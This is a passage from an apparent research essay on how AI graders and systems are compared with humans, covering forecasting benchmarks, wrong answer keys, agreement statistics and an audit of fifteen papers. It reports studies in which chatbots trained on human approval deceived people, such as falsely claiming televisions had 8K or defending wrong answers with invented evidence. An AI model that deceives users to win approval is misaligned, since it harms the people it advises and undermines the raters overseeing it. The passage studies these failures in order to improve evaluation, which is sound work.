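Scores on the index are also hard to compare over time. *The copier line* reports that the superforecasters' index fell by 4.7 points in four months because the scale's reference point had moved, although their underlying adjusted score had not changed. Anyone who compared an AI system with them on the chart in both months would have seen it gain on them, even though they had made no new forecasts.

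The market price is another benchmark for forecasters. On market questions, entrants see the current price, which pools the judgments of everyone trading, and they could simply copy it. *The copier line* compares 527 forecasters on ForecastBench with the price they were shown and finds that 442 scored worse and none demonstrably better. So an AI system can match the superforecasters' median and still add no information beyond the market price. For a company that wants forecasts on questions without a market, the dataset questions are a more useful test, since they have no market price to copy.

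Results from outside live benchmarks deserve more suspicion. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of parity claims, describes a system with a Brier score of 0.108, against 0.111 for the superforecaster median, on two rounds of ForecastBench that had already resolved. When a question has already resolved, a web search may turn up the answer, and the system's developers did find leaks in 1.65% of search results. ForecastBench avoids such leaks in live use by asking only about future events. The developers also tested the system on 64 open markets, which they considered too few to distinguish its performance from the market consensus. The review concludes that nobody had yet tested parity rigorously enough to rule out leaks and noise.

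My reading of these results would be too strong if it ignored the frozen baseline, and too weak if it ignored the trend.

On this benchmark's mix of questions, the best systems are probably about as accurate as the 2024 superforecasters were. Asking superforecasters to answer a new round alongside the current models would settle most of the dispute within weeks.

### When the answer key is wrong

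Most tasks have no event that reveals the answer, so someone has to work it out in advance. If that person makes a mistake, a system that answers correctly loses a point.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems from experts in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and specialists in neighboring fields considerably longer. Many are variations on a recent paper. One, for example, requires redoing a published calculation about five-dimensional black holes in four dimensions, which means adapting the equations and solving them numerically. The researchers turned every answer into numbers that are hard to guess, so scoring didn't need a labeler or an AI grader.

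OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems when it could search the web and run code, at an average cost of $2.33 per problem. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 solved 46 with the same tools. Without web search, both solved 46. No system solved the remaining problem, which was to find an equation that produces a given curve. Its solution depends partly on a loose reading of the question.

Astra's first score was nearly 90%, according to *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026). Chandra and colleagues reviewed Astra's apparent errors with the experts who had supplied the problems and found subtle mistakes in several of the experts' solutions. After the experts corrected these mistakes, Astra's answers were right in each of those cases.

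A rise from nearly 90% to 98% corresponds to about five problems. This gives a rough human baseline, which the study otherwise lacks. If five of the 50 original solutions were wrong, the experts got 90% right on problems they chose themselves, compared with 98% for Astra. Astra alone was right on five problems and the expert alone on one. If they were equally accurate, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 22% of the time. The data therefore don't establish that Astra is more accurate than the experts, but they are strong evidence against its being much less accurate. The comparison favors the experts in one respect, because each worked only in their own specialty while Astra worked in all of them. Some of the experts had help from AI tools.

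Checking only the answers that a system appears to get wrong can introduce bias. Corrections can then only raise the system's score, because nobody reexamines the problems where the system and the key agree. The bias is probably small here, since two independent mistakes would rarely lead to the same long number. But the expert and the system could make the same mistake if, for instance, both relied on a faulty formula in the same published paper. Rechecking a random sample of the matching answers would show how common such shared errors are.

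Wrong answer keys are a widespread problem in physics tests. Sous (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had faculty and graduate researchers review six popular benchmarks. Most of the audited answers that had been marked wrong were marked that way because of a wrong reference answer, a faulty grader or an unclear question. After the experts repaired or removed the flawed items, GPT-5.6 Sol's average score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% on the physics part of the HLE benchmark, and from 61.0% to 87.2% on a condensed matter benchmark. Part of the rise may come from removing questions, since the remaining ones could be easier. Even so, a paper that compared the uncorrected 47.3% with a human score would have badly understated the model's ability.

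Here, right answers were marked wrong because they differed from an expert's, whereas Wen and colleagues' evaluators accepted wrong answers because they looked right. As systems improve, errors in the answer key will account for a larger share of their apparent errors, so human-level claims near the top of a scale will depend increasingly on how carefully someone checked the key.

A correct calculation is also only part of a physicist's work. Chandra and colleagues point out that it comes late in research, after someone has built a theory, asked a good question about it and made the question computable. They report, from experience rather than measurement, that current agents are poor at choosing interesting problems and at switching to a simpler one when the first proves too hard. A score of 98% on TheoPhysEval therefore supports a claim only about calculations, though tests of AI research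 ability try to measure more of a physicist's work.

### Effects in use

A correct answer can fail to help anyone, and people can be happy with advice that later costs them money. To measure whether an output helped, researchers have to follow what people do after they receive it.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, did so in a simulation. A chatbot advised customers who were choosing among three products. It knew every product's features, while the customer had to ask. Each customer had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and the researchers scored the purchase as follows:

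- 0 if the customer bought nothing
- −1 if the product did not meet the requirement
- the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, if it did.

If the cheapest 8K television costs $800 and the customer buys one for $1,000, the score is 0.8. If the chatbot talks the customer into buying a television without 8K, the score is −1.

Liang and colleagues trained the chatbot on ratings that customers gave right after the conversation. Satisfaction rose steadily during training, but the average purchase score fell and ended below zero, meaning that customers would have done better, on average, to buy nothing. In one example, the trained chatbot told a customer that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did.

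The simulated customers then saw the result of the purchase before giving a rating. The chatbot trained on these later ratings improved on both satisfaction and purchases. The same customers gave a much better training signal once they knew how the purchase had turned out.

A language model played the customers, so the size of the effect among real shoppers is uncertain. But in an online study by Liang and colleagues, real participants made better purchases and were more satisfied with the chatbot trained on later ratings. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF pushed the share of replies with a perfect satisfaction rating above 80%, while unverified claims and technically true but misleading statements became more common in a shopping test. On the panel reading, a grader that predicted the immediate ratings perfectly would be human-level in both studies, but it would be the wrong thing to train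 on.

In a study of actual software work, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. At the top of that range, activity is 2.8 times its former level, and there are fewer than half as many releases per unit of activity. This could happen even if the extra code is good, because releases also depend on review, testing and decisions about what to build, which AI may not have sped up as much, and each release may contain more than before. But a claim that AI multiplies a programmer's output by 2.8 would be true only if output meant coding activity rather than releases.

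Measuring rare effects in use also requires a large sample. Suppose one chatbot reply in 1,000 leads to harm when human reviewers check the replies, and 1.5 in 1,000 when the AI grader does. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the company would need about 78,000 replies under each arrangement. With the 100 replies of the original test, it would most likely record no harm under either arrangement, and the grader would look as good as the human reviewers.

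### Outcomes that people help decide

Some results that look like outcomes are partly the opinions of the people in the comparison. For example, a researcher may want to know whether human reviewers or an AI reviewer better predicts which papers a scientific conference accepts, but acceptance depends partly on the human reviewers' opinions. A common measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen accepted paper has a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

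The human scores have an advantage in this comparison because the conference uses them to decide which papers to accept. If reviewers rolled dice and the conference accepted the papers with the highest rolls, the human scores would have an AUC of 1 despite containing no information about the papers. An AI reviewer that could see the true quality of every paper would have an AUC of 0.5. Real reviewers do much better than dice, but their scores have the same kind of advantage, so a higher human AUC can't show how much of the difference comes from better judgment. The MT-Bench reanalysis had a milder form of this flaw because it scored labelers against a majority that included their own votes.

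A fairer test would use human reviews that the decision-makers never saw, such as reviews from an extra reviewer for each paper. The human and the AI would then both be predicting other people's decision. This would remove the human's advantage, but acceptance would still be a pooled judgment. Learning which of them better recognizes good research would require following the papers, including the rejected ones, for years to see which results hold up.

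The chatbot company will face a version of this problem once it starts using its grader. In the opening example every reply went out, so the record of harm covered all of them. When the grader blocks replies, the company can see which of the replies it let through were harmful, but not whether the blocked ones would have been, so a grader that blocked nearly everything would have an excellent record. The company could have pharmacists check a random sample of blocked replies against reference works, which costs more than a labeler's opinion but puts nobody at risk. Sending the sample to users would also show whether the replies do harm, but it would be indefensible for anything like a wrong dose.

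## A worked case in which the three readings disagree

Suppose the chatbot company now has thousands of replies, each in fact either harmful or safe. Ninety percent are ordinary, and each labeler judges them correctly with probability 0.85. The other 10% are deceptive, like the reply with the plausible but wrong dose, and each labeler judges them correctly with probability 0.20. Labelers work alone, so their mistakes are independent within each kind of reply.

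These invented numbers determine how well people do:

- A labeler is right on 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.785 of the replies.
- Two labelers agree when both are right or both are wrong. That happens on 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745 of ordinary replies and 0.20² + 0.80² = 0.680 of deceptive ones, or 0.739 overall.
- By the majority-vote formula, a majority of five is right on 0.973 of ordinary replies and 0.058 of deceptive ones, or 0.882 overall.

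Voting removes most of the scattered mistakes on ordinary replies, but on deceptive ones it raises the error rate from 80% to 94%.

### Three graders

The company tries three graders. The popular-answer grader always gives the answer most people would give, so it is right on every ordinary reply and wrong on every deceptive one. The perfect grader is always right. The random-error grader is right on 0.785 of the replies, exactly as often as a labeler, but it makes its mistakes at random on both ordinary and deceptive replies.

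The popular-answer grader agrees with a labeler on 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.845 of replies. The perfect grader agrees with a labeler whenever the labeler is right, which happens on 0.785 of replies. The random-error grader agrees with a labeler when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on 0.785² + 0.215² = 0.662 of replies. The same steps give the other figures.

| | Agrees with a labeler | Agrees with the majority of five | Is right |
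|---|---|---|---|
| Another labeler | 0.739 | 0.825 | 0.785 |
| The majority of five other labelers | 0.825 | 0.942 | 0.882 |
| Popular-answer grader | 0.845 | 0.970 | 0.900 |
| Perfect grader | 0.785 | 0.882 | 1.000 |
| Random-error grader | 0.662 | 0.718 | 0.785 |

The popular-answer grader beats the perfect one on both agreement measures. The random-error grader matches people on outcomes but fails the labeler and panel readings by a wide margin. The company would reject even the perfect grader if it required a grader to match the panel as well as a second panel of five would, because the perfect grader scores 0.882 and the second panel would score 0.942.

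An error on an ordinary reply lowers a grader's expected agreement with a labeler from 0.85 to 0.15, but an error on a deceptive reply raises it from 0.20 to 0.80. The popular-answer grader errs on every deceptive reply and no others. Deceptive replies are a tenth of the total, so its expected agreement is 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.06 higher than the perfect grader's.

The company could not have detected the problem from the labels. If the correct answer for every deceptive reply were reversed, the labelers would be right on 80% of those replies and the popular-answer grader would be perfect, but every label and agreement rate would stay the same. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety*, makes the general point that complete agreement between two judges is consistent with any level of accuracy, while disagreement shows that they can't both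 be perfect. Disagreement can also set a tighter limit on their accuracy. In a sample of 25 MT-Bench comparisons, the benchmark's authors called 10 ties and GPT-4 called 3. Using only counts like these, Corrada-Emmanuel showed that no answer key would let both judges exceed about 46% accuracy on all three possible verdicts.

Choosing among real graders by agreement can also pick a poor one. Guerdan and colleagues had five commercial models rate toxic comments. The grader chosen using the usual agreement measures performed 34% worse than the one chosen after allowing for comments with several reasonable ratings. Their standard was still human judgment, so this doesn't show how often agreement favors graders that are factually wrong.

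### Changing the share of deceptive replies

The next table varies the share of deceptive replies and keeps the labelers' accuracy on each kind fixed.

| Deceptive share | Two labelers agree | Popular-answer grader agrees with a labeler | Perfect grader agrees with a labeler | Popular-answer grader is right | Majority of five is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.745 | 0.850 | 0.850 | 1.000 | 0.973 |
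| 5% | 0.742 | 0.848 | 0.818 | 0.950 | 0.928 |
| 10% | 0.739 | 0.845 | 0.785 | 0.900 | 0.882 |
| 20% | 0.732 | 0.840 | 0.720 | 0.800 | 0.790 |
| 30% | 0.726 | 0.835 | 0.655 | 0.700 | 0.699 |

With no deceptive replies, the popular-answer and perfect graders are the same. As the share of deceptive replies rises to 30%, the popular-answer grader's accuracy falls by 30 points, but its agreement with labelers falls by only 1.5 points, so a company that monitored agreement would hardly notice the drop in accuracy.

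The perfect grader does worse as the share of deceptive replies rises. Above about 18%, it agrees with labelers less often than they agree with each other, so it no longer counts as human-level on the labeler reading. On the panel reading, it falls behind another labeler at about 17%.

Hiring more labelers doesn't help much. When 10% of replies are deceptive, a majority vote of eleven labelers is right on 89.9% of all replies, and no panel of any size can do better than 90%. *Jury Theorems* (2021), an encyclopedia entry on the mathematics of majority votes, traces this limit to influences that all the voters share. The majority in a very large group is right only as often as those influences point toward the truth.

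A large panel can do worse than one person. In *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) imagine voters who are right with probability 0.99 on the easy half of their problems and 0.49 on the difficult half, so each voter is right 74% of the time. The majority vote of a very large group is nearly always right on the easy problems and nearly always wrong on the difficult ones, so its accuracy is close to 50%.

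Training a model on human approval can also change the deceptive share. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, models trained this way defended wrong answers with invented or selectively chosen evidence. The flaw in the reading task makes the size of that effect uncertain. But a company that measured its labelers on an older chatbot's replies couldn't assume they would do as well on replies from one trained to win their approval.

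### When one reading implies another

Agreement is good evidence of accuracy when labelers make independent errors, the panel measures the right thing, the test has the same mix of items as actual use, and all errors are equally serious.

Independence does most of the work. Suppose every labeler is right with the same probability p, above one half, on every item. A grader with accuracy a then agrees with a labeler at the rate

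ap + (1 − a)(1 − p) = (1 − p) + (2p − 1)a.

The agreement rate rises with the grader's accuracy, a, so the more accurate of two graders always agrees with the labelers more often. A grader that agrees with labelers as often as they agree with each other must therefore be at least as accurate as they are. If the panel reading requires a grader to agree with the majority as often as another labeler does, the same holds there, and all three readings give the same verdict.

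Lehner (2015) proved in *Estimating the Accuracy of Automated Classification Systems Using Only Expert Ratings* that expected agreement is sure to rise with accuracy only if labelers behave as though they all have the same chance of being right on every item and all wrong answers are equally likely. If this held in the example, with two possible answers, labeler accuracy p would satisfy p² + (1 − p)² = 0.739, so p would be 0.845. The labelers' actual accuracy is only 0.785.

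Differences in item difficulty alone can reverse a ranking. Suppose labelers are right with probability 0.95 on half the items and 0.60 on the rest. A grader that errs on 5% of all items, all easy, agrees with a labeler 73% of the time. A second grader that errs on 15%, all hard, agrees 74.5% of the time, so it ranks higher despite making more errors. A perfect grader would still rank first, because labelers are right more often than not on both kinds of item.

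Shared errors also make unanimous votes less reliable. If five labelers were each right on 78.5% of replies and their errors were independent, a unanimous panel would be wrong about 0.15% of the time. In the example, it is wrong 7.6% of the time, almost always on a deceptive reply. At least four of the five labelers agree on 64% of the replies that the majority gets wrong, so sending only close votes for review would miss most of the errors. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, 2026) found a similar pattern in how consistently language models answered financial questions. Of their wrong answers, 60% had a consistency of at least 0.8 out of a maximum of 1.

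An all-AI panel doesn't remove the problem. The errors of two labelers in the example have a correlation of 0.23. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.21 across ten AI graders built from five open-weight models. Three graders from different companies, which were more accurate, had an average correlation of 0.56. These three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independence would predict, compared with 5.5 times for three labelers in the example. The example's degree of dependence is therefore realistic for AI graders, although a correlation alone doesn't show whether the shared errors come from deceptive items or ordinary difficulty.

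The panel also has to measure recognition of harm in both deceptive and ordinary replies. If pharmacists were right on 85% of each kind, the example would reduce to the first row of the table.

A test result is an average, so it depends on the mix of items. A popular-answer grader is right 95% of the time on a test where 5% of the replies are deceptive, but it will be right only 70% of the time in use if 30% of the replies there are deceptive. Lehner notes that people who want high agreement on complex problems usually have to select simple, unrepresentative test cases. Sampling test items at random from the replies the grader will be used on avoids this, but the sample needs to be redrawn as those replies change.

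Finally, accuracy counts every error the same. Suppose 200 of 1,000 replies are harmful, including all 100 deceptive ones:

| | Harmful replies missed | Safe replies flagged |
|---|---|---|
| A labeler | 95 | 120 |
| Popular-answer grader | 100 | 0 |
| Random-error grader | 43 | 172 |

The popular-answer grader makes the fewest errors. But if missing a harmful reply is more than about three times as bad as flagging a safe one, the random-error grader does less damage. If it is more than 24 times as bad, which is not extreme for a reply that could poison someone, even a single labeler does less damage than the popular-answer grader.

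### Certifying accuracy from agreement alone

*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2023) examines whether agreement can prove that a model is more accurate than people when nobody knows the correct answers. Its method calculates an upper bound on the labelers' average accuracy and a lower bound on the model's accuracy. If the model's lower bound is above the labelers' upper bound, the model must be more accurate than the average labeler.

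For K labelers, with aᵢⱼ as the agreement rate between labelers i and j, the ceiling is

U = √[(1/K²) × Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢⱼ].

The sum includes each labeler's agreement with themselves, which is 1. The theorem assumes that if one labeler is right, another is at least as likely to be right as usual. Two labelers agree whenever both are right, so under this assumption they agree at least as often as the product of their accuracies. Averaging over all pairs and taking the square root gives the ceiling.

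The floor L is the model's agreement rate with the pooled judgment. It rests on a second assumption, that where the pooled judgment is wrong, the model is at least as likely to give the right answer as any particular wrong one. With two possible answers, this means the model is right on at least half of the panel's errors. Agreement and accuracy can differ only on those errors, where repeating the panel's answer counts toward agreement and giving the right answer counts toward accuracy. If the model gives the right answer at least as often as it repeats the panel's, its agreement rate can't exceed its accuracy.

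The example satisfies the first assumption because a labeler is right more often on replies that another labeler got right (83.3%) than on replies overall (78.5%). With five labelers, U = √[(5 + 20 × 0.7385)/25] = 0.889, well above their true accuracy of 0.785.

| | Floor L | True accuracy | Above the ceiling of 0.889? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular-answer grader | 0.970 | 0.900 | Yes |
| Perfect grader | 0.882 | 1.000 | No |
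| Random-error grader | 0.718 | 0.785 | No |

The popular-answer grader violates the second assumption because it is right on only 20% of the majority's errors. As a result, its supposed floor is 7 points above its true accuracy. The certificate's conclusion that the grader is more accurate than the average labeler happens to be true (0.900 against 0.785), but a company that required 95% accuracy and relied on the floor would wrongly accept the grader. If 45% of replies were deceptive, the conclusion would be false. The floor would still be above the ceiling, at 0.959 against 0.879, but the grader would be right on 55.0% of replies and the average labeler on 55.8%.

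The perfect grader satisfies both assumptions but gets no certificate with five labelers. It would get one with eleven, because the floor (0.899) would then be above the ceiling (0.873). Xu, Walder and Xu also use a tighter, approximate ceiling that leaves out self-agreement. In this case that ceiling is 0.859, and the perfect grader passes it even with five labelers.

A larger sample can't correct a false assumption. The method allows for sampling error by lowering the floor and raising the squared ceiling by chosen amounts t. For N items, the chance that sampling error exceeds a given allowance is at most exp(−2Nt²). With 1,000 replies, the popular-answer grader would get its certificate with about 99% confidence. More replies would raise that confidence, but the floor would still be 7 points too high.

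Xu, Walder and Xu tested their assumptions on two tasks, finding the most common color and finding the most common shape, with 100 images for each. Both assumptions held. On shapes, the weaker model was right on 57.9% of the images that the human majority got wrong, and the stronger one on 89.5%. These percentages match 11 and 17 out of 19 images, so the evidence is thin. The models had also learned to detect and count objects in computer-generated images, so there was little reason to expect them to repeat people's mistakes.

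The published certificates are for models that were much more likely to do so. On SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the best model's floor was 0.919 and the average labeler's approximate ceiling was 0.879, which gave over 99.9% confidence that the model beat the average labeler. But developers usually train such models on labels from the same kind of people, so a model can also learn the errors those people share. Without true answers for SNLI, nobody can tell whether the second assumption held.

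Xu, Walder and Xu recommend collecting some true answers to check against. In the example, this would take little work. Among 100 randomly chosen replies with known outcomes, the majority would be wrong on about 12, and the popular-answer grader would be right on only two or three of those. A grader that was right on half of the majority's errors would get two or fewer out of 12 right only about 2% of the time.

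## How papers use the phrase

A paper may compare an AI system with people without using the phrase "human-level". It may instead call a grader "comparable to human annotators" or "a reliable proxy for human judgment". Sorting such claims requires rules strict enough that two people working separately would classify a paper the same way.

### A sorting procedure

1. Find the strongest sentence about how the system compares with people, or about whether it can stand in for them. If the abstract and the body differ, use the abstract and note any limit that the body adds. If there is no such sentence, the paper makes no human-level claim.
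2. Find what the system was scored against. If it was one person's labels at a time, the paper measures the labeler reading. If it was a majority, an average or a dataset's existing labels, the paper measures the panel reading. If it was a result that needs nobody's opinion, the paper measures the outcome reading.
3. Find the human figure next to the system's score. Check that it uses the same reference answer and the same measure.
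4. Find the rule for calling a match, which may be a margin, a test, a range or only an adjective.
5. Sort the conclusion by the use it would justify. "As consistent as another annotator" is the labeler reading. "A proxy for human judgment" is the panel reading, because it covers people in general. If a paper simply calls a grader reliable or fit to score a benchmark, that is the outcome reading, because readers will take the scores to be correct.

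In a mixed case, a paper measures one reading of "human-level" and draws a conclusion about another. The most important mixed cases go from the labeler reading to the panel or outcome reading. The argument is missing a step, but the claim can still be true. For example, the MT-Bench paper's step from individuals to "the majority of humans" may have been correct.

The opening rule excludes some papers that look relevant. In *ProactBench* (2026), Harfi, Salimi and colleagues had people compare a model's ordinary replies with replies it wrote after reading a guide to anticipating users' needs. Leaving out ties, people preferred the guided replies in 80% of 144 comparisons. Nobody compared the model with a person, so the result shows only which replies people preferred. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), five medical experts read descriptions of features inside a model and predicted which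 passages would activate them. Their average prediction correlated at 0.81 with the actual activity. The experts were testing the descriptions, and their performance was not a standard for any system to match.

A system's score can change a lot depending on how the human answers it is compared with are combined. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, describes a grader that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts 51% of the time.

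### Fifteen papers

The table below applies the procedure to 15 papers, 14 of them from 2026. They were hand-picked from searches for phrases such as "human-level", "human parity", "expert-level", "comparable to inter-annotator agreement" and "indistinguishable from human annotators", so they can't show how common any practice is in the field. The sample also leaves out papers that make no comparison with people. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) found that researchers who study how well models estimate their own uncertainty rarely check their automated graders against people. In the *HumanVQA* audit, about half of the benchmark reports had no human baseline.

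Eight of the papers check an AI grader built for a particular job:

- *One Assistant, Many Memories* (2026): replies from an assistant that serves a group of people
- *RECITE* (2026): revisions to eligibility criteria, such as the rules on who can join a clinical trial
- *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026): whether entries in two databases describe the same thing
- *AVENUE* (2026): edits to video with sound
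- *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026): how chatbots respond when a user disagrees
- *Ask or Answer* (2026): replies to people who bring up health misinformation
- *EUDAIMONIA* (2026): whether chatbot replies break rules against undesirable behavior
- *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026): whether generated text is grammatical and makes sense.

Two of the papers are about alignment training. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compares the costs of safety training across languages. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents invent training methods, so their paper is also about automated research. The paper by El Assadi and colleagues is about capability benchmarks.

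Two of the papers come from interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) uses graders to judge descriptions of single neurons. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) uses them to judge explanations of circuits, which are groups of components that do a task together. The last two papers concern automated science. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) uses graders to score proposed laws, and *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) uses them to decide whether an AI reviewer noticed errors planted in scientific papers.

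| Paper | People | Pooling rule | Reference answer | Match rule | Measured | Concluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *One Assistant, Many Memories* | 3 labelers | Majority | Majority verdict | Same level as two labelers | Panel | Labeler |
| *RECITE* | 10 experts | None | An expert's rating | Within the range among experts | Labeler | Labeler |
| *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* | 2 labelers | Average | Average rating, checked against known answers | None, ranks the graders | Panel | Panel |
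| *AVENUE* | 13 labelers | None | Other labelers' choices | "Close" to the human figure | Labeler | Outcome |
| *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* | 2 experts | None | One expert's labels | Similar kappa | Labeler | Labeler |
| *Ask or Answer* | 3 PhD students | Average | Average rating | "Reasonably well" | Panel | Panel |
| *EUDAIMONIA* | 6 labelers | None | One labeler's verdict | Kappas about 0.05 apart | Labeler | Labeler |
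| *Sampling More, Getting Less* | 3 authors | None | Individual labels | No fixed rule | Labeler | Panel |
| *Who Pays More for Safety?* | 1 native speaker per language | None | That speaker's choice | "Substantial" kappa | Labeler | Panel |
| Chen and colleagues | 28 researchers | Best idea for each problem | Benchmark scores | Higher score | Outcome | Outcome |
| El Assadi and colleagues | 1 or 2 people per task | Average score | Dataset labels | Outside the human 95% interval | Panel | Panel |
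| *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* | 3 graduate students | None, leave-one-out | Other two labelers' answers | Alternative annotator test, ε = 0.15 | Labeler | Panel |
| *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* | 2 labelers | Lower score | Lower of the two scores | Kappa, with one weak score dropped | Panel | Panel |
| *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* | 5 experts | Combined label | Combined label | Within the range among experts | Panel | Outcome |
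| Zubeldia and colleagues | 1 author | None | That author's verdicts | None, reports agreement | Labeler | Labeler |

Six of the 15 are mixed. The table has a column for the people because Narayanan showed that the same grader can match one panel but not another.

### Human and AI scores that don't compare

A common mistake is to measure a grader's agreement with the pooled judgment of several people, then compare it with the agreement between two individuals. The grader in *One Assistant, Many Memories* decides whether a reply meets each of several criteria. It matched the majority of three labelers on 89.3% of these decisions, which the paper calls the same level as the 89.8% average agreement between two labelers.

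But a person would usually match a majority more often than they match another individual. If labelers split in the same proportion on every criterion, 89.8% agreement means that 94.6% of them choose the more popular answer. A majority of three gives that answer 99.2% of the time, so a fourth person would match the majority on 93.9% of decisions. At the other extreme, where all the disagreement comes from criteria that divide people evenly, a fourth person would match the majority on only 89.8%. The grader is therefore between 0.5 and 4.6 points below a person.

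On criteria that deduct points, every error the grader made was a penalty the majority would not have given. Because these errors all go in the same direction, they add up over many replies instead of partly canceling out, as disagreements between people do. The grader's average score was 0.13 lower than the majority's, but the grader ranked the three assistants in the same order as every labeler did.

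*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* makes the same kind of comparison. Its grader for whether a proposed law is valid had a kappa of 0.82 with the combined label of five experts, while kappas between pairs of experts ranged from 0.82 to 0.91. The grader was therefore at the bottom of the human range, even with the advantage of a pooled reference. The more direct comparison is with individual experts. Across the paper's three scores, the graders' kappas with individual experts ranged from 0.66 to 0.88, against 0.62 to 0.91 between experts. These figures support a claim that the graders agree with experts about as well as another expert would, but they don't show that the scores are right, which matters for a benchmark about scientific laws.

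*Sampling More, Getting Less* concludes that its automated evaluation "can approximate human judgment". It reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.759 for humans and an accuracy of 80.9% for the grader. These are different measures, so they don't show whether the grader did better or worse than a person.

### Matches without a margin

Several papers claim a match with humans without saying how large a difference would have ruled it out. In *RECITE*, kappas among the experts ranged from 0.531 to 0.823, and the grader's kappa with the experts was 0.694. *RECITE* concludes that the grader is "not measurably worse than a representative human rater" for ratings on a scale from 0 to 4. If a grader only has to fall within the human range, the people who agree least set the standard. If four of the chatbot company's labelers had kappas of 0.8 with each other and the fifth guessed, the range would start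 near 0 and almost any grader would fall inside it.

The grader in *RECITE* did much worse at judging whether a revision was acceptable, with a kappa of 0.292, than it did on the 0–4 scale. The paper reports both results but keeps the 0–4 scale as its main measure because a yes-or-no answer loses information about partial agreement. That reason is fair, but anyone who has to accept or reject a revision needs the yes-or-no answer, and the evidence for the grader on that question is weak.

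Two papers recommend graders that agreed with people less than people agreed with each other. In *AVENUE*, the grader agreed with individual labelers 67.0% of the time, while labelers agreed with each other 71.1% of the time. The gap was wider in a leave-one-out comparison (72.5% against 79.2%) and in a measure of how similarly they ranked the edits (0.353 against 0.546). *AVENUE* still calls the grader a "reliable primary evaluator". In *Ask or Answer*, the grader's chance-corrected agreement with the average of three people was 0.55, while agreement between any two of those people was at least 0.63. *Ask or Answer* calls the grader "a reliable proxy for human evaluation at scale". Both graders may be good enough to compare systems, but neither paper's results support a claim of human-level agreement.

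*Who Pays More for Safety?* has no measure of agreement between people to compare its grader with. One native speaker each of English, Korean and Chinese compared about 100 pairs of replies, and the grader's kappas with them were between 0.627 and 0.657. The paper calls this "substantial" agreement, following a 1977 convention that applies the word to any kappa between 0.61 and 0.80, regardless of how well people do on the task. Because each language had only one labeler, the study doesn't show whether a second native speaker would have reached 0.5 or 0.9.

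A grader can also match the level of agreement between experts when that agreement is weak. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, the grader had a kappa of 0.52 with an expert on one category, and two experts had a kappa of 0.54 with each other. The paper takes this as a sign that the category is hard to apply, which is more sensible than presenting it as a success for the grader. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), by contrast, the ratings of nine labelers had an average correlation of 0.967 with each other, so noise in their ratings could explain very little of any disagreement with a grader.

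### Conclusions that go too far

Even when a paper compares outcomes, the comparison may not fully support its conclusion. Chen and colleagues gave AI agents ten alignment failures to fix, including deception and agreeing with a user's false belief. The agents proposed training methods, which the team scored on benchmarks. For seven of the failures, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety also proposed 30 ideas. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven.

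The researchers and the AI agents worked under very different conditions. A researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea and no chance to revise it after seeing results. The AI agents worked in groups of five for up to 48 hours and saw the score of each attempt. The best AI method was also selected from about 150, and the best human idea from about four. If all methods were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the highest score of 150 would typically be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, and the highest of four about 1.

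Chen and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They call the human methods "one-shot" in the abstract, and say in the body that the result is not a direct comparison and that taking the best of 150 inflates the AI's score. They go further in the abstract, suggesting that current agents "may not need guidance from experienced researchers". They base this on another experiment, in which 30 runs that started from a human idea did no better than 30 that didn't. But people had already provided guidance by choosing which failures to fix and which benchmarks to use.

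Some conclusions become broader when other papers repeat them. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a review of agreement measures, reports that AI graders can "equal or even exceed human reliability" and infers that human labels are no longer an unquestioned standard. The inference may be right, since people make mistakes, but reliability here means consistency, and a grader that repeats the most common mistakes is also very consistent. The review does warn that consistent models can reproduce systematic biases.

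Claims that a model is "state of the art" have similar problems. Oh (2026), in *Position*, examined ten public benchmarks and found that in more than half of the comparisons between top models, the winner lacked an advantage readers would assume it had, such as a meaningful lead or better results on most tasks. Rewording can solve part of the problem, as it did when Lee and colleagues dropped "human-level" from their conclusion about AI feedback.

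### Claims that fit the evidence

*EUDAIMONIA* concludes that its grader is "approximately as consistent" with people as people are with each other "on this rubric". As evidence, it reports that the grader agreed with individual labelers on 86.7% of 180 verdicts and that pairs of labelers agreed on 88.9% of 90. If the verdicts are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −10 to +6 points. That range justifies the qualifier "approximately", and the grader would fail a non-inferiority test with a margin of 5 points.

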